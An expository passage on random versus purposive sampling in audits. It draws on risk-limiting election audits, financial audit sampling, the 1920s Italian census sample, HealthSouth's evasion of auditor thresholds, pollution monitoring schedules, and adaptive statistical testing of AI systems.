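Here o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the winner's margin by one or two votes, and u₁ and u₂ are the corresponding numbers for understatements. The diluted margin, m, is the winner's lead divided by all ballots cast. In Lindeman and Stark's example, the winner has 4,000 votes out of 10,000 ballots and the runner-up has 3,500, so m is 5%. With no discrepancies, 96 ballots are enough. Each one-vote overstatement adds 28 ballots. Each two-vote overstatement adds 140, because a working machine should almost never give one candidate's vote to another.

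For a 5% risk limit, the 4.8 in the formula becomes about 6.2. The following figures assume two candidates, no blank ballots and a correct report:

| Reported result | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 153 | 32 |
| 55–45 | 608 | 63 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 2,400 | 125 |
| 51–49 | 15,000 | 312 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 60,000 | 623 |

Halving the margin doubles the work in a comparison audit but quadruples it in a polling audit.

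If the machines report totals only for batches of ballots, officials can use ballot polling or count whole batches by hand and compare the totals. Stark (2023) proposes a third method, ONEAudit, which lets them check individual ballots even with only batch totals. He estimates that ONEAudit would confirm an accurate statewide result in California at a 5% risk limit with about 70 ballots, whereas a batch comparison would need about 26,700. Georgia's 2022 audit, which compared batches, covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark calculates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

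### Colorado's audits

Colorado has run risk-limiting audits since 2017. Boulder County (2026) notes that 63 of the 64 counties take part, while San Juan County counts its ballots by hand. The state's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the risk limit for comparison audits at 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones.

To select the ballots, officials generate a 20-digit random seed at a public meeting and feed it into software whose code is public. Anyone with the seed and the list of ballots can reproduce the selection. The state also publishes a hash of each county's records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash is useful only if the county commits to its records before the seed is known, since otherwise someone could correct just the records the auditors will check.

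Adams County (2026), near Denver, used a 3% risk limit for the June 2026 primary. Its auditors checked 191 of 95,537 ballot cards in one round and found no discrepancies. In one contest, a Democratic primary for the state senate, Adrienne Benavidez beat Alex Ryckman by 10,550 votes to 5,907. Her lead was 28% of the two candidates' votes, but the diluted margin was only 4.86% because most of the county's cards contained no vote for either of them. The formula above requires about 150 clean cards for that margin and risk limit, so 191 was enough. Only about 33 of the 191 would be expected to contain a vote for either candidate.

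KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026) reports that Coloradans cast 2,738,648 ballots in the November 2026 general election and that the state certified the results on 27 November. The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State announced on 19 November that the audit had found no discrepancies caused by voting-system errors. Her department says no audit since 2017 has found any.

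An audit can confirm the outcome and still find discrepancies. The state's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists several likely causes, including auditors fetching the wrong ballot and voters marking theirs unclearly. Another is a "voting system limitation", where the machine counts a mark that the voter tried to cancel without choosing anyone else. The state considers that the system is working as designed in these cases, even though the recorded vote differs from what the voter intended. A state team assigns the causes after the audit and describes its judgements as not definitive. The stopping rule takes account of a discrepancy's size and direction, but not its cause.

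The risk limit applies to the contests that the Secretary of State selects for the audit. Auditors record discrepancies in other contests on the sampled cards, but they don't draw more ballots to meet the limit in those contests.

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, as Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reported. James Talarico had beaten Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. With that margin and a 5% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would sample roughly 420 ballots on average.

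### The paper trail and the manifest

The risk limit depends on the paper ballots being right. If someone swaps ballots before the machines scan them, the paper and the machine records agree, and the audit confirms the wrong winner. If someone swaps them after the scan, the audit may lead to a full hand count that overturns a correct result.

Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to verify first that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, and warn that without such evidence the audit "might be mere theater". They prefer hand-marked ballots because voters may not check a record that a machine prints for them.

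Officials also need a complete ballot manifest, which lists every container and the number of ballots in it. The manifest is the sampling frame, so auditors cannot draw a ballot from a box that the county left off the list. Lindeman and Stark advise comparing the manifest's total with the number of ballots in the results, and counting the ballots in the containers sampled. In Adams County, the manifest and the machine records both had 95,537 cards, but this match would not reveal a box that the county had neither scanned nor listed. A completeness test would start from a separate record, such as the number of voters who returned a ballot.

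### Financial records

Election auditors borrowed some of their methods from accountants. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain, much as monetary unit sampling selects payments by their size.

Shekhar and colleagues brought the idea of a risk limit back to accounting in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. The auditor estimates what fraction of the money in a set of transactions is misstated, to a chosen accuracy and confidence. After checking each transaction, the auditor calculates an interval for that fraction. If the chosen confidence is 95%, then in at least 95% of audits all the intervals, from first to last, contain the true fraction. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. If it never is,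 the auditor checks every transaction, as in an election audit.

The auditor can also use an AI model's predictions about which transactions are likely to be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 invoices of €1,000 each, and a model flags 100 of them. The auditor makes 100 draws, returning each invoice to the pool, and gives every flagged invoice nine times the chance of an unflagged one. On average, half of the draws then fall on flagged invoices. To correct for the unequal chances, the auditor counts each draw of a wholly false invoice as €2,000 of projected error if the invoice was flagged and €18,000 if it was not.

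The intervals remain valid even if the model is bad, but the auditor will take longer to reach a narrow one than with a good model. Purposive selection of suspicious invoices does not guarantee valid intervals.

### Adaptive tests of AI systems

People who test AI systems often check only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one in light of earlier results and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Ordinary statistical methods can't handle this kind of sampling, but Zhou and colleagues show that anytime-valid tests can, if the tester asks a suitable question.

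The audit tests whether the system has a failure mode, defined as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which its average score falls below a threshold. In a constructed example, the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that some group has an accuracy of 65%. At each step, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and checks the answer. The auditor's score starts at 1. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.65 / 0.85, or 0.76, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.35 / 0.15, or 2.33. If every group meets the 85% requirement, this score cannot rise on average, whichever group the auditor picks next. If the auditor reports a failure mode only when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false report is at most 5%.

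To pass a system, the auditor uses a separate score that rises with correct answers. The auditor first decides how many cases to use for exploring the system and starts this score only after using them all. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test could usefully pass the system earlier, because the auditor might still find a failing group. If every group the auditor chooses after exploring is failing, the chance of passing the system is at most 5%.

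Neither guarantee ensures that the auditor will examine the groups that fail. A pass means that this auditor's strategy did not settle on a failing group. It supports a conclusion about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any existing failure mode, and even then the proof applies only as the budget grows without limit.

In simulations with 448 science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave an imaginary AI system a weakness in chemistry and let different auditors test it on at most 250 cases each. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the system. Those who chose cases based on earlier answers found the weakness more often, and an auditor who already knew where it was could prove it existed with about 15 to 25 cases.

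The researchers also tested a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which a check of the average would have missed.

Election officials who cannot confirm a winner from a sample can count every ballot. Most AI systems have a practically endless range of possible inputs, so auditors cannot test them all, and an audit may end without a conclusion. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, the result applies only to the kind of cases the auditor writes. The experiments counted only weaknesses affecting at least 5% of inputs, so a system that fails on one request in a thousand could pass even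 a strong auditor's test.

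## Records chosen by judgement: the Italian census sample and HealthSouth

Election officials select ballots at random. Auditors who know their records well often expect to do better by choosing records themselves, either to represent the whole or to catch the worst cases. In the 1920s, Italian statisticians tried to choose a representative sample of census records this way. The outside auditors of HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, relied partly on choosing records to catch the worst cases, and the company's staff learned to evade their checks.

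### Twenty-nine Italian districts

In November 1926 Italy's Central Institute of Statistics had to clear the rooms that held the household sheets of the 1921 census. It had already published the results and would normally have destroyed all the sheets, but it decided to keep about 15% of the 8.3 million so that later researchers could study questions nobody had thought important in 1921. Gini and Galvani (1929), in *Di una applicazione del metodo rappresentativo all'ultimo censimento italiano della popolazione*, describe how they chose which sheets to keep.

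Gini and Galvani decided to keep whole districts, which was quick and would allow local comparisons later. Italy had 214 districts, not counting the newly acquired provinces. Gini and Galvani calculated that 29 districts drawn at random had only about an 8% chance of matching the national average income to within 1.5%, so they chose the districts by judgement.

They chose districts using seven traits: birth, death and marriage rates, the share of men in farming, the share of people living in towns and villages rather than scattered houses, average taxable income, and altitude. They listed the districts by birth rate and took every tenth one, then added some large and medium-sized cities. This sample matched the national birth rate but not the other traits. They added and swapped districts, checking the averages after each change, until they had 29 districts whose averages were close to the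 national figures on all seven traits.

Gini and Galvani called a figure insufficiently representative if it was more than 10% off. They then tested the sample on two traits they had not used in choosing it, natural population growth and population density, and on other features of all nine traits:

| What they compared | Number of comparisons | More than 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the seven traits used in choosing | 7 | 0 |
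| Averages of the two other traits | 2 | 1 |
| How unequal the districts were in each trait | 9 | 7 |
| The whole distribution of each trait | 9 | 4 |
| Correlations between pairs of traits | 36 | 32 |

Natural growth came out within 2%, as expected, since it is the birth rate minus the death rate and the sample matched both. Density was 11.5% too low. The sample contained none of the most crowded districts, such as Naples and Milan, and matching the averages did not require it to include any.

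The errors in the correlations look very large, such as 3,900% for marriage rates and income. That figure exaggerates the damage, because a percentage error can be that large only if the true correlation was close to zero. But 32 failures out of 36 are too many to explain this way. A researcher who used the sheets to study how income relates to marriage would have got a wrong answer, even though the sample matched the country well on both averages.

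Gini and Galvani concluded that a sample is representative only of particular features of particular traits, and that a partial survey can never fully replace a complete one. Their results do not show that 29 districts drawn at random would have done better, and they calculated that such a draw would probably have missed the average income by more than 1.5%. They noted that a random draw from the country's 8,354 communes would have been better than one from its districts, but communes' boundaries changed too often for the comparisons they wanted to make.

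### Neyman's argument for random selection

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman compared the two methods in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), using the Italian sample as his main example. Many statisticians then considered the methods about equally good. Neyman argued that purposive selection works only if the trait of interest has a straight-line relationship with the traits used for matching.

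His numerical example has 18 people in three groups of six. The matching trait has the value −1 in the first group, 0 in the second and 1 in the third, so it averages zero. A sample with one person from the first group, five from the second and one from the third also averages zero, so it looks balanced. If the trait of interest averages −9, 0 and 9 in the three groups, this sample gives the right overall average of zero. If the middle group averages 9 instead, the true average rises to 3, but the sample gives 5.1 because five of its seven members come from that group. An estimate that weights each group by its size in the population gives 2.9 from the same seven people.

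An investigator needs extensive data on the population to check the straight-line assumption. Neyman had such data for Italy, and when he plotted average income against the birth rate for all the districts, the line was far from straight.

Neyman also objected to the size of the districts. A person who stakes £100 on a single even bet wins or loses £100, while someone who makes a hundred £1 bets will rarely win or lose more than £20. Choosing 29 large districts is close to making a single bet, but it is hard to use many small units when an investigator has to balance several averages by hand. Neyman suggested treating each of the 214 districts as a group and drawing communes at random within it.

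Neyman's main argument was that random selection lets an investigator calculate an interval around the estimate and know how often such intervals will miss the truth, whatever the population is like. He proposed the name "confidence interval" in this paper. Purposive selection can also give excellent results, which he attributed to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck", but nobody can tell from the sample itself whether the investigator was lucky.

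Neyman allowed records to have different chances of selection. If an investigator divides the population into groups, the most precise estimate comes from drawing in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose an auditor has 40,000 small invoices whose errors have a standard deviation of $10 and 9,000 larger ones with a standard deviation of $100. The products are 400,000 and 900,000, so of 130 draws the auditor would take 40 from the small invoices and 90 from the larger ones. The Russian statistician Chuprov had found the same rule ten years earlier, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*. Neyman warned that a bad guess at the standard deviations can make the estimate less precise than drawing in proportion to size alone. A bad guess does not bias the estimate, provided the auditor weights each group by its real size.

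### A small preference in a large sample

A formula published in 2018 gives the exact error of any sample, however someone chose it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, showed that the difference between the average of the checked records and the average of all records is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of records checked, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across all records, and ρ is the correlation across all records between being checked and the quantity. If the quantity is 1 for a bad record and 0 for a good one, ρ is negative when bad records are less likely to be checked.

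To prove the formula, let R equal 1 for each record the auditor checks and 0 for the rest. The covariance of R with the quantity equals f times the difference between the two averages. By definition, it also equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), since √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the formula, with no assumption about the population.

In a constructed example, an auditor checks 10,000 of a million records, or 1%. The true error rate is 5%, so σ is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218. If ρ is −0.005, the result is

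−0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.218 = −0.0108

The auditor sees an error rate of 3.9%, when the true rate is 5%. Treating the records as a random sample, the auditor would calculate a 95% interval of 3.5% to 4.3%, well below the true rate. A random sample of only about 400 records would typically miss the true rate by the same amount.

Even a correlation of −0.005 represents a substantial preference for good records here. The auditor has found 392 bad records, where a random sample would contain about 500. A bad record had a 0.78% chance of being checked and a good one a 1.01% chance, so bad records were about three-quarters as likely to be chosen as good ones.

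Checking more records helps less than one might expect. With the same million records and the same ρ:

| Records checked | Error rate seen | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 400 |
| 100,000 | 4.7% | 4,400 |
| 500,000 | 4.9% | 38,000 |

A preference for certain records stops mattering only when the auditor has checked nearly all the records. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) makes the same point about polls. A survey of 99% of the population would be almost exactly right even if it were somewhat biased, but a survey that is merely very big gets little of this benefit.

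Under random selection, ρ varies around zero by about one divided by the square root of the number of records in the population, which is 0.001 for a million records. The auditor's −0.005 is five times that. Because this variation shrinks as the population grows, a fixed ρ produces an error that grows relative to that of a random sample. Meng calls this the law of large populations. With ten million records, a sample of 10,000 and the same ρ, the auditor would find an error rate of only 1.6%.

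This law's importance to an auditor depends on whether ρ stays the same as the population grows. If bad records are always three-quarters as likely to be selected as good ones, about 3.9% of the sampled records will be bad whatever the population's size, and ρ will shrink as the population grows. Meng had evidence of a persistent ρ in at least one setting. In a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, he found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

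An auditor cannot use the formula to correct a result, because calculating ρ requires knowing the errors in the unchecked records. The auditor can still use it to judge how strong a preference for certain records would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Haphazard selection

Haphazard selection can produce such a preference without anyone intending it. Suppose a fifth of a company's files are thick, and errors appear in 13% of the thick files and 3% of the thin ones, for an overall error rate of 5%. If an auditor is half as likely to pick any given thick file as any given thin one, perhaps because thick files are awkward to pull out, the expected error rate in the sample is 4.1%.

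For a sample of 60 files, this bias of 0.9 percentage points is small compared with the standard error of about 2.8 points, but it still affects the decision. With 59 files, the auditor who dislikes thick files would get a clean sample about 8.4% of the time, against 4.9% for a random sample.

The auditor could instead favour thick files that look interesting, and would then overstate the error rate. A modest bias does limited harm in a control test with a small sample, but haphazard selection is a poor basis for a monetary projection or a claim about a large archive.

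### HealthSouth and the predictable threshold

HealthSouth ran rehabilitation hospitals and surgery centres from Birmingham, Alabama. In March 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief executive, Richard Scrushy. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2003), HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. When earnings fell short of Wall Street's expectations, Scrushy allegedly told the accounting staff to "fix it". A jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2005, as Accounting Today's *SEC poised to file civil charges against Scrushy* reported. The final judgment in the civil case ordered him to pay $81 million, according to the SEC's *Richard M. Scrushy*.

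In double-entry bookkeeping, false income needs a matching entry elsewhere, so the staff also invented assets. By the third quarter of 2002, assets were overstated by at least $800 million, according to the SEC's *Commission Action Seeks Injunction, Money Penalties, Officer and Director Bar* (2003). Some of the false entries added equipment or other fixed assets to the books of individual facilities. The SEC alleged that the staff knew the outside auditors questioned such additions only above a certain amount, and that they kept the false ones below it. The staff also varied the amounts from one hospital to another to avoid suspicion.

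Hiding such a large sum in small entries takes many entries, but HealthSouth had many facilities to spread them across. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold was $10,000 and that all $800 million consisted of additions just below it. The staff would have needed about 80,000 entries, an average of fewer than three per quarter at each of 2,000 facilities over the 15 quarters from early 1999.

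Checking all the large entries is a sensible rule if errors are accidental. It fails against someone who knows the rule and can choose the size of the entries. In another constructed example, a dishonest accountant wants to add $3 million of false assets to a ledger, either in one entry or in 300 entries of $10,000 scattered through it. The table shows the chance that the auditor selects at least one false entry:

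| What the auditor checks | One false entry of $3 million | 300 false entries of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry above $10,000 | 100% | 0% |
| A random 1% of entries | 1% | 95% |
| The entries containing every millionth dollar, from a random start | 100% | about 95% |

Under the threshold rule, the accountant can avoid detection by splitting the fraud into smaller entries. Splitting makes detection more likely if auditors select entries at random, and makes little difference if they use monetary unit sampling, as the European Court of Auditors does. Even an accountant who knows exactly how monetary unit sampling works has no safe way to arrange the entries, as long as nobody can predict the starting point.

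These chances apply only if the auditor recognises a false entry after selecting it. Invoices can be forged, so the better test for equipment is to visit the hospital and look for it.

A checklist can be as predictable as a threshold. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 2003, Teresa Sanders, HealthSouth's chief internal auditor until 1999, described a 50-point checklist that Scrushy had asked her to draw up for inspections of the facilities. She called the inspection, known as the "Pristine Audit", a cosmetic walk-through that had nothing to do with the financial books. Even if the checklist had been better, a manager who knew its 50 points could have prepared for those and neglected everything else.

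Sanders audited the books of individual facilities but had no access to the corporate books. Some of the false entries were added to the accounts after the facilities had completed their monthly reports. An auditor working from those reports could not have found these entries by any method of selection, because they were not in the sampling frame.

Diana Henze, who prepared HealthSouth's quarterly consolidations, noticed the problem without sampling anything. She told the hearing that earnings jumped in 1998 after she reran a quarter's consolidation. Her supervisor said the company was releasing reserves it had set aside earlier. When earnings jumped again the next year, she told him that reserves could not explain such a swing, and in late 1999 she complained to the compliance department. But neither she nor the compliance officer who received her complaint could see the documents behind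 the suspicious entries.

An auditor with full access could have followed up this clue quickly, because the difference between two runs of the same consolidation must come from the entries made between them. Checking all of those entries is purposive selection, and here it would have been far more efficient than randomly sampling the whole ledger.

### Selecting by risk

The advantage can be very large when the auditor has a good idea of where the errors are. Suppose an archive of 40,000 records contains 100 false ones, and 80 of these are among 1,000 records that look suspicious. An auditor who checks 50 of the suspicious records at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one false record. The chance is 12% if the 50 records are drawn at random from the whole archive. An auditor who wants to stop a known kind of fraud therefore has little reason to sample from the whole archive.

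The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, has for years selected most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, and a smaller number at random. To judge the risk, inspectors consider factors such as the client's business and the difficulty of the accounting. This directs their limited time to the audits most likely to be deficient, so the PCAOB cautions that the audits it inspects are not necessarily a representative sample of a firm's work.

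A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. A firm performs 1,000 audits, and deficiencies occur in 20% of the 200 risky ones and 5% of the other 800, or 8% overall. If inspectors review 45 risky audits and five others, they can expect to find deficiencies in 18.5% of the 50. If they review only risky audits the following year, the expected rate rises to 20%, which could be mistaken for a decline in quality even though the firm's work has not changed.

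Publishing the results for the randomly selected audits separately would partly solve this problem. The group may be too small for a precise estimate, but its confidence interval would apply to the firm's audits in general.

### Balanced samples and models

Gini and Galvani's idea of matching a sample to known averages survives in a different form. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Deville and Tillé combined balancing with random selection in 2004, and statisticians, especially in France, now use their method for surveys of businesses. The investigator still requires the sample to match known totals, such as the number of employees in each region, but a computer selects the businesses at random, and each has a known chance of inclusion. The matching makes the estimate more precise for anything closely related to those totals, and the known chances keep the estimate valid when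 the relationship is weak or curved.

An auditor can also choose records deliberately and rely on a model to draw conclusions about the others. Neyman accepted that this is justified if the model holds. He gave the example of an investigator who wants to know how one quantity changes with another and so selects cases with very high and very low values of the second. An auditor might do this to learn how the error in freight charges grows with distance, if the same formula produces every charge. Three short routes and three long ones could reveal more than six random ones. But if clerks enter half of the charges by hand, the model doesn't apply to those charges.

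Such methods are easiest to justify when the auditor can test the assumption on other data, and hardest when someone benefits from making that assumption false, as at HealthSouth, or when the company under audit picks the records itself.

### Checking the critical records and sampling the rest

Neyman's formula for the uncertainty of a stratified estimate shows why auditors can check the large or suspicious records in full and sample the rest at random. Each group adds a term proportional to the number of its records left unchecked, so a group checked in full adds no uncertainty.

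Suppose a hospital company has recorded $900 million of additions to its fixed assets, and an auditor divides them into three groups:

| Group | Entries | Recorded value | What the auditor checks | Overstatement found or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries above $100,000 | 400 | $500 million | all | $6 million found |
| Smaller entries typed in after the end of a quarter | 600 | $20 million | all | $8 million found |
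| All other entries | 49,000 | $380 million | 190 selections, one per $2 million | $3 million projected |

In the third group, the auditor finds one entry that is wholly false and one overstated by half. Adding the two taints and multiplying by the interval gives (1 + 0.5) × $2 million, or $3 million. The best estimate for the whole ledger is therefore $17 million.

Only the third group needs an allowance for sampling risk. The Stringer bound gives an upper limit on its overstatement, at 95% confidence, of (3.00 + 1.75 × 1 + 1.55 × 0.5) × $2 million, or about $11 million. Adding this to the $14 million already found, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the total overstatement is no more than about $25 million.

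Without the random sample, the auditor would know of $14 million in errors but could conclude nothing about the other $380 million. With only a random sample at the same $2 million interval, only about ten selections would fall among the $20 million of late entries. The auditor would probably notice a problem but miss most of the false entries.

The auditor has to define the groups before looking at the sampled records. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to move an awkward error into the group checked in full. Suppose the wholly false entry in the third group is for $8,000. Moving it would reduce its contribution to the estimated total error from $2 million to $8,000, although the auditor found it by chance and other entries like it probably exist. If it points to a new kind of fraud, the auditor should search for more examples and keep the original projection at least until that search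 is complete.

The rules for the first two groups can become known without much harm, because an accountant who avoids those groups only moves the false entries into the third. The selection from the third group has to remain unpredictable until the company can no longer change its records. The auditor can obtain a fixed copy of the complete list and then generate the random starting point, as Colorado's election officials do with ballots.

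## Pollution reports: chosen days and chosen auditors

HealthSouth's staff could hide false entries because they knew which amounts the auditors would question. A local government or a factory has a similar advantage if it knows on which days someone will measure the air, or if it chooses and pays the person who measures it. Two studies of environmental reporting estimated how much difference this makes by comparing the official measurements with a second set.

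### Monitoring one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of particulate matter (fine dust and soot) in outdoor air. Between 2001 and 2013 it used readings from more than 1,200 sites to judge whether counties met the limits. A county that fails has to impose stricter rules on its factories and may lose federal approval for road projects.

Most of these monitors drew air through a filter that a technician had to collect and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day, so it let many sites use the six-day schedule. Because six and seven have no common factor, this schedule covers each day of the week equally often. It would produce a sound systematic sample if nobody reacted to it, but the EPA published each year's dates in advance.

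Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block in each 10 km by 10 km square. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites with a monitor on the six-day schedule. Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days (95% interval about 0.8% to 2.4%). They were roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored day.

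An average gap of 1.6% is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the gap was much larger where a county had more to lose. It exceeded 7% where the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and there was no gap where the level had been far below the limit.

A 7% gap is enough to change whether a county meets the limit. Suppose a county's air has 7% more particles on unmonitored days all year, and its true annual average is 15.8 micrograms. The monitor would record an average of about 14.9, just within the limit. This is only an illustration, because the satellite measures the whole column of air at one moment of the day, while the monitor measures air near the ground for 24 hours. The EPA also averaged three years of readings, so a county would have had to maintain the gap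 for a long time.

### Why the air was cleaner on monitored days

Neither weather nor traffic has a natural six-day cycle, so the published schedule is the obvious explanation. Zou tested it in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. Zou found no detectable gap around sites that measured every day, but the 95% interval runs from about −1.3% to 1.8% after adjusting for season and weather, so the comparison doesn't rule out a gap of 1.6%.

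The evidence from 490 sites that closed is better. The gap around them was 2.1% while the monitors operated and disappeared afterwards, although the EPA's calendar still applied elsewhere. After the closures, pollution rose by about 2.3% on days that would have been monitored, compared with similar sites that stayed open, and hardly changed on other days. This suggests that someone had been reducing pollution on monitored days, not moving it to the days in between. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured other hazardous pollutants, for which there was no legal limit to enforce.

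It is harder to say who was responsible. Zou suspects local governments played a part, because they bear some of the penalties and know last month's readings, while factories usually don't. On bad days, many local governments issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on other days. Zou calculates that the schedule influenced about 100 of them.

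These warnings are direct evidence that some governments responded to the schedule, but they can't explain much of the gap. Governments issued an extra warning on only about one monitored day in a thousand, so even if each one had removed all pollution for the day, the average monitored day would have been only 0.1% cleaner.

Industry probably accounts for more of the gap. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have dirty air, past violations and many jobs in mining or wood products. Wood-products plants run at roughly 60% of capacity and can easily postpone some work, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock. But this is a correlation across counties, and Zou had no records of individual plants changing their output on monitored days.

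### What a check of some months proves

The EPA at least spread its monitored days over the whole year. An auditor who uses block selection has no direct evidence about the records outside the block. Suppose the auditor of the ambulance service checks every call from January to March and none from later months, and that every month has the same number of calls. Let f be the share of the months checked, p the error rate in them, and q the unknown error rate in the others. The error rate for the year is

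f × p + (1 − f) × q

Without further assumptions, q could be anything from 0 to 1. The rate for the year therefore lies between f × p and f × p + (1 − f).

| Months checked | Error rate in those months | Lowest possible rate for the year | Highest possible rate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 4% | 1% | 76% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |

Even if three months are clean, 30,000 of the year's 40,000 calls could still have wrong times. More careful work on those three months would not help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the months the auditor didn't check. If the auditor had instead checked only a random 100 calls from the first quarter and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% for that quarter, and the limit for the year would rise only from 75% to 75.75%.

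The range is even wider for pollution because pollution has no maximum, whereas the share of a month's calls that are wrong can't exceed 100%. Clean readings on some days therefore set no upper limit on the annual average.

### Assumptions about the unchecked months

An auditor can narrow the range by stating how different the unchecked months could be. If their error rate is at most d higher than the rate in the checked months, the rate for the year is at most

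p + (1 − f) × d

With three clean months, the upper limit is 3% if the auditor allows a difference, d, of four percentage points, and 7.5% if the auditor allows ten. Readers who disagree with the assumed d can use their own value.

An assumption about the ratio of error rates is useless when the checked months are clean, which is when an auditor would most like to rely on it. Suppose the auditor assumes that the error rate in the unchecked months is at most three times as high. If 2% of the calls in the first quarter are wrong, the upper limit for the year is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6%, or 5%. But if the first quarter has no errors, three times zero is zero, and the auditor would conclude that the whole year is free of errors.

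The auditor can also work backwards from the tolerable error. With an error-free first quarter and a tolerable error of 5%, the report fails only if more than 6.7% of the calls in the other nine months are wrong. The auditor then has to judge whether an error rate that high is plausible.

Past audits can help with this judgement. If earlier auditors checked all twelve months for several years and the quarters never differed by more than two points, a d of four points looks cautious. The auditor should also find out whether the staff, software or workload changed after March. Past audits are much less useful if the service has since learned which months the auditor checks.

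Independent evidence from the unchecked months is better, such as patients' complaints or the telephone company's list of calls. Zou's satellite data are similar because they directly measure the difference between checked and unchecked days. The auditor could also draw a small random sample from the other nine months. If 59 sampled calls are all correct, the error rate for those months is below 5% with 95% confidence. Combined with a fully checked and clean first quarter, this gives an upper limit of 3.75% for the year without assuming that the months resemble one another.

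### Controls tested before the end of the year

Financial auditors face this problem when they spread their work over the year. They may test a company's controls in the summer, although their opinion on those controls applies to a specific date, usually the last day of the financial year. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, describes the further work, known as a roll-forward, that the PCAOB requires for the remaining period.

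Suppose an auditor draws 59 payments at random from January to September and finds that a manager properly approved all of them. In October the company replaces its payment software. The sample shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the payments up to September lacked approval, but it provides no evidence about payments made with the new software. If a quarter of the year's payments came after September and none of them had approval, the failure rate for the year could be as high as 0.75 × 5% + 25%, or about 29%. The sample is even weaker evidence about the controls on 31 December, because the company had replaced the software by then.

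After a change like this one, the auditor needs a new sample. A few further tests and some questions to the staff might have been enough if the same people had kept using the same software.

### Random dates without notice

Choosing dates at random and keeping them secret solves much of the problem. Suppose a factory breaks its pollution limit on 73 days a year, or one day in five. An inspector who announces 12 visits may never see a violation, because the factory can stay within the limit on those days. With 12 random, unannounced visits, the inspector has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one violation.

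Spreading the visits across the year also matters. If the factory breaks the limit only throughout one month, perhaps while its filters are being repaired, 12 days drawn at random from the whole year have about a 35% chance of missing that month. One random day in each month can't miss it. But after a visit on the 4th, the factory would know it is safe until the next month, so the inspector should sometimes visit twice in a month.

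Auditing existing records is easier because nobody needs to be on site on a particular day. The auditor can wait until the year is over and draw individual records from all twelve months.

Random dates are less convenient for air monitors that use filters. Zou notes that the field and laboratory work needs planning, and that local governments might leak a secret calendar drawn up in advance. Collecting a filter every day and having the laboratory analyse a random sixth of them would get around this, but would save only part of the cost.

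More frequent monitoring is another option. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was only about 0.3%, which could be chance. But Zou found a significant response around the subset of these sites that were far from any daily monitor, so measuring every third day doesn't eliminate the problem. Continuous monitors would eliminate it if they kept running, but at the pace Zou observed, they would not replace all the filters for fine particles until 2035.

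Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with groups of monitors that seemed to shut down strategically. They compared the shutdowns with local air quality alerts. The alerts reflect the government's own forecasts, so a monitor that tends to stop on alert days may have stopped because someone expected a bad reading. An auditor who averages the remaining days assumes the missing ones were typical. The worst-case calculation counts them as unchecked, which is safer when the monitor's operator has a reason to want those readings missing.

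### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

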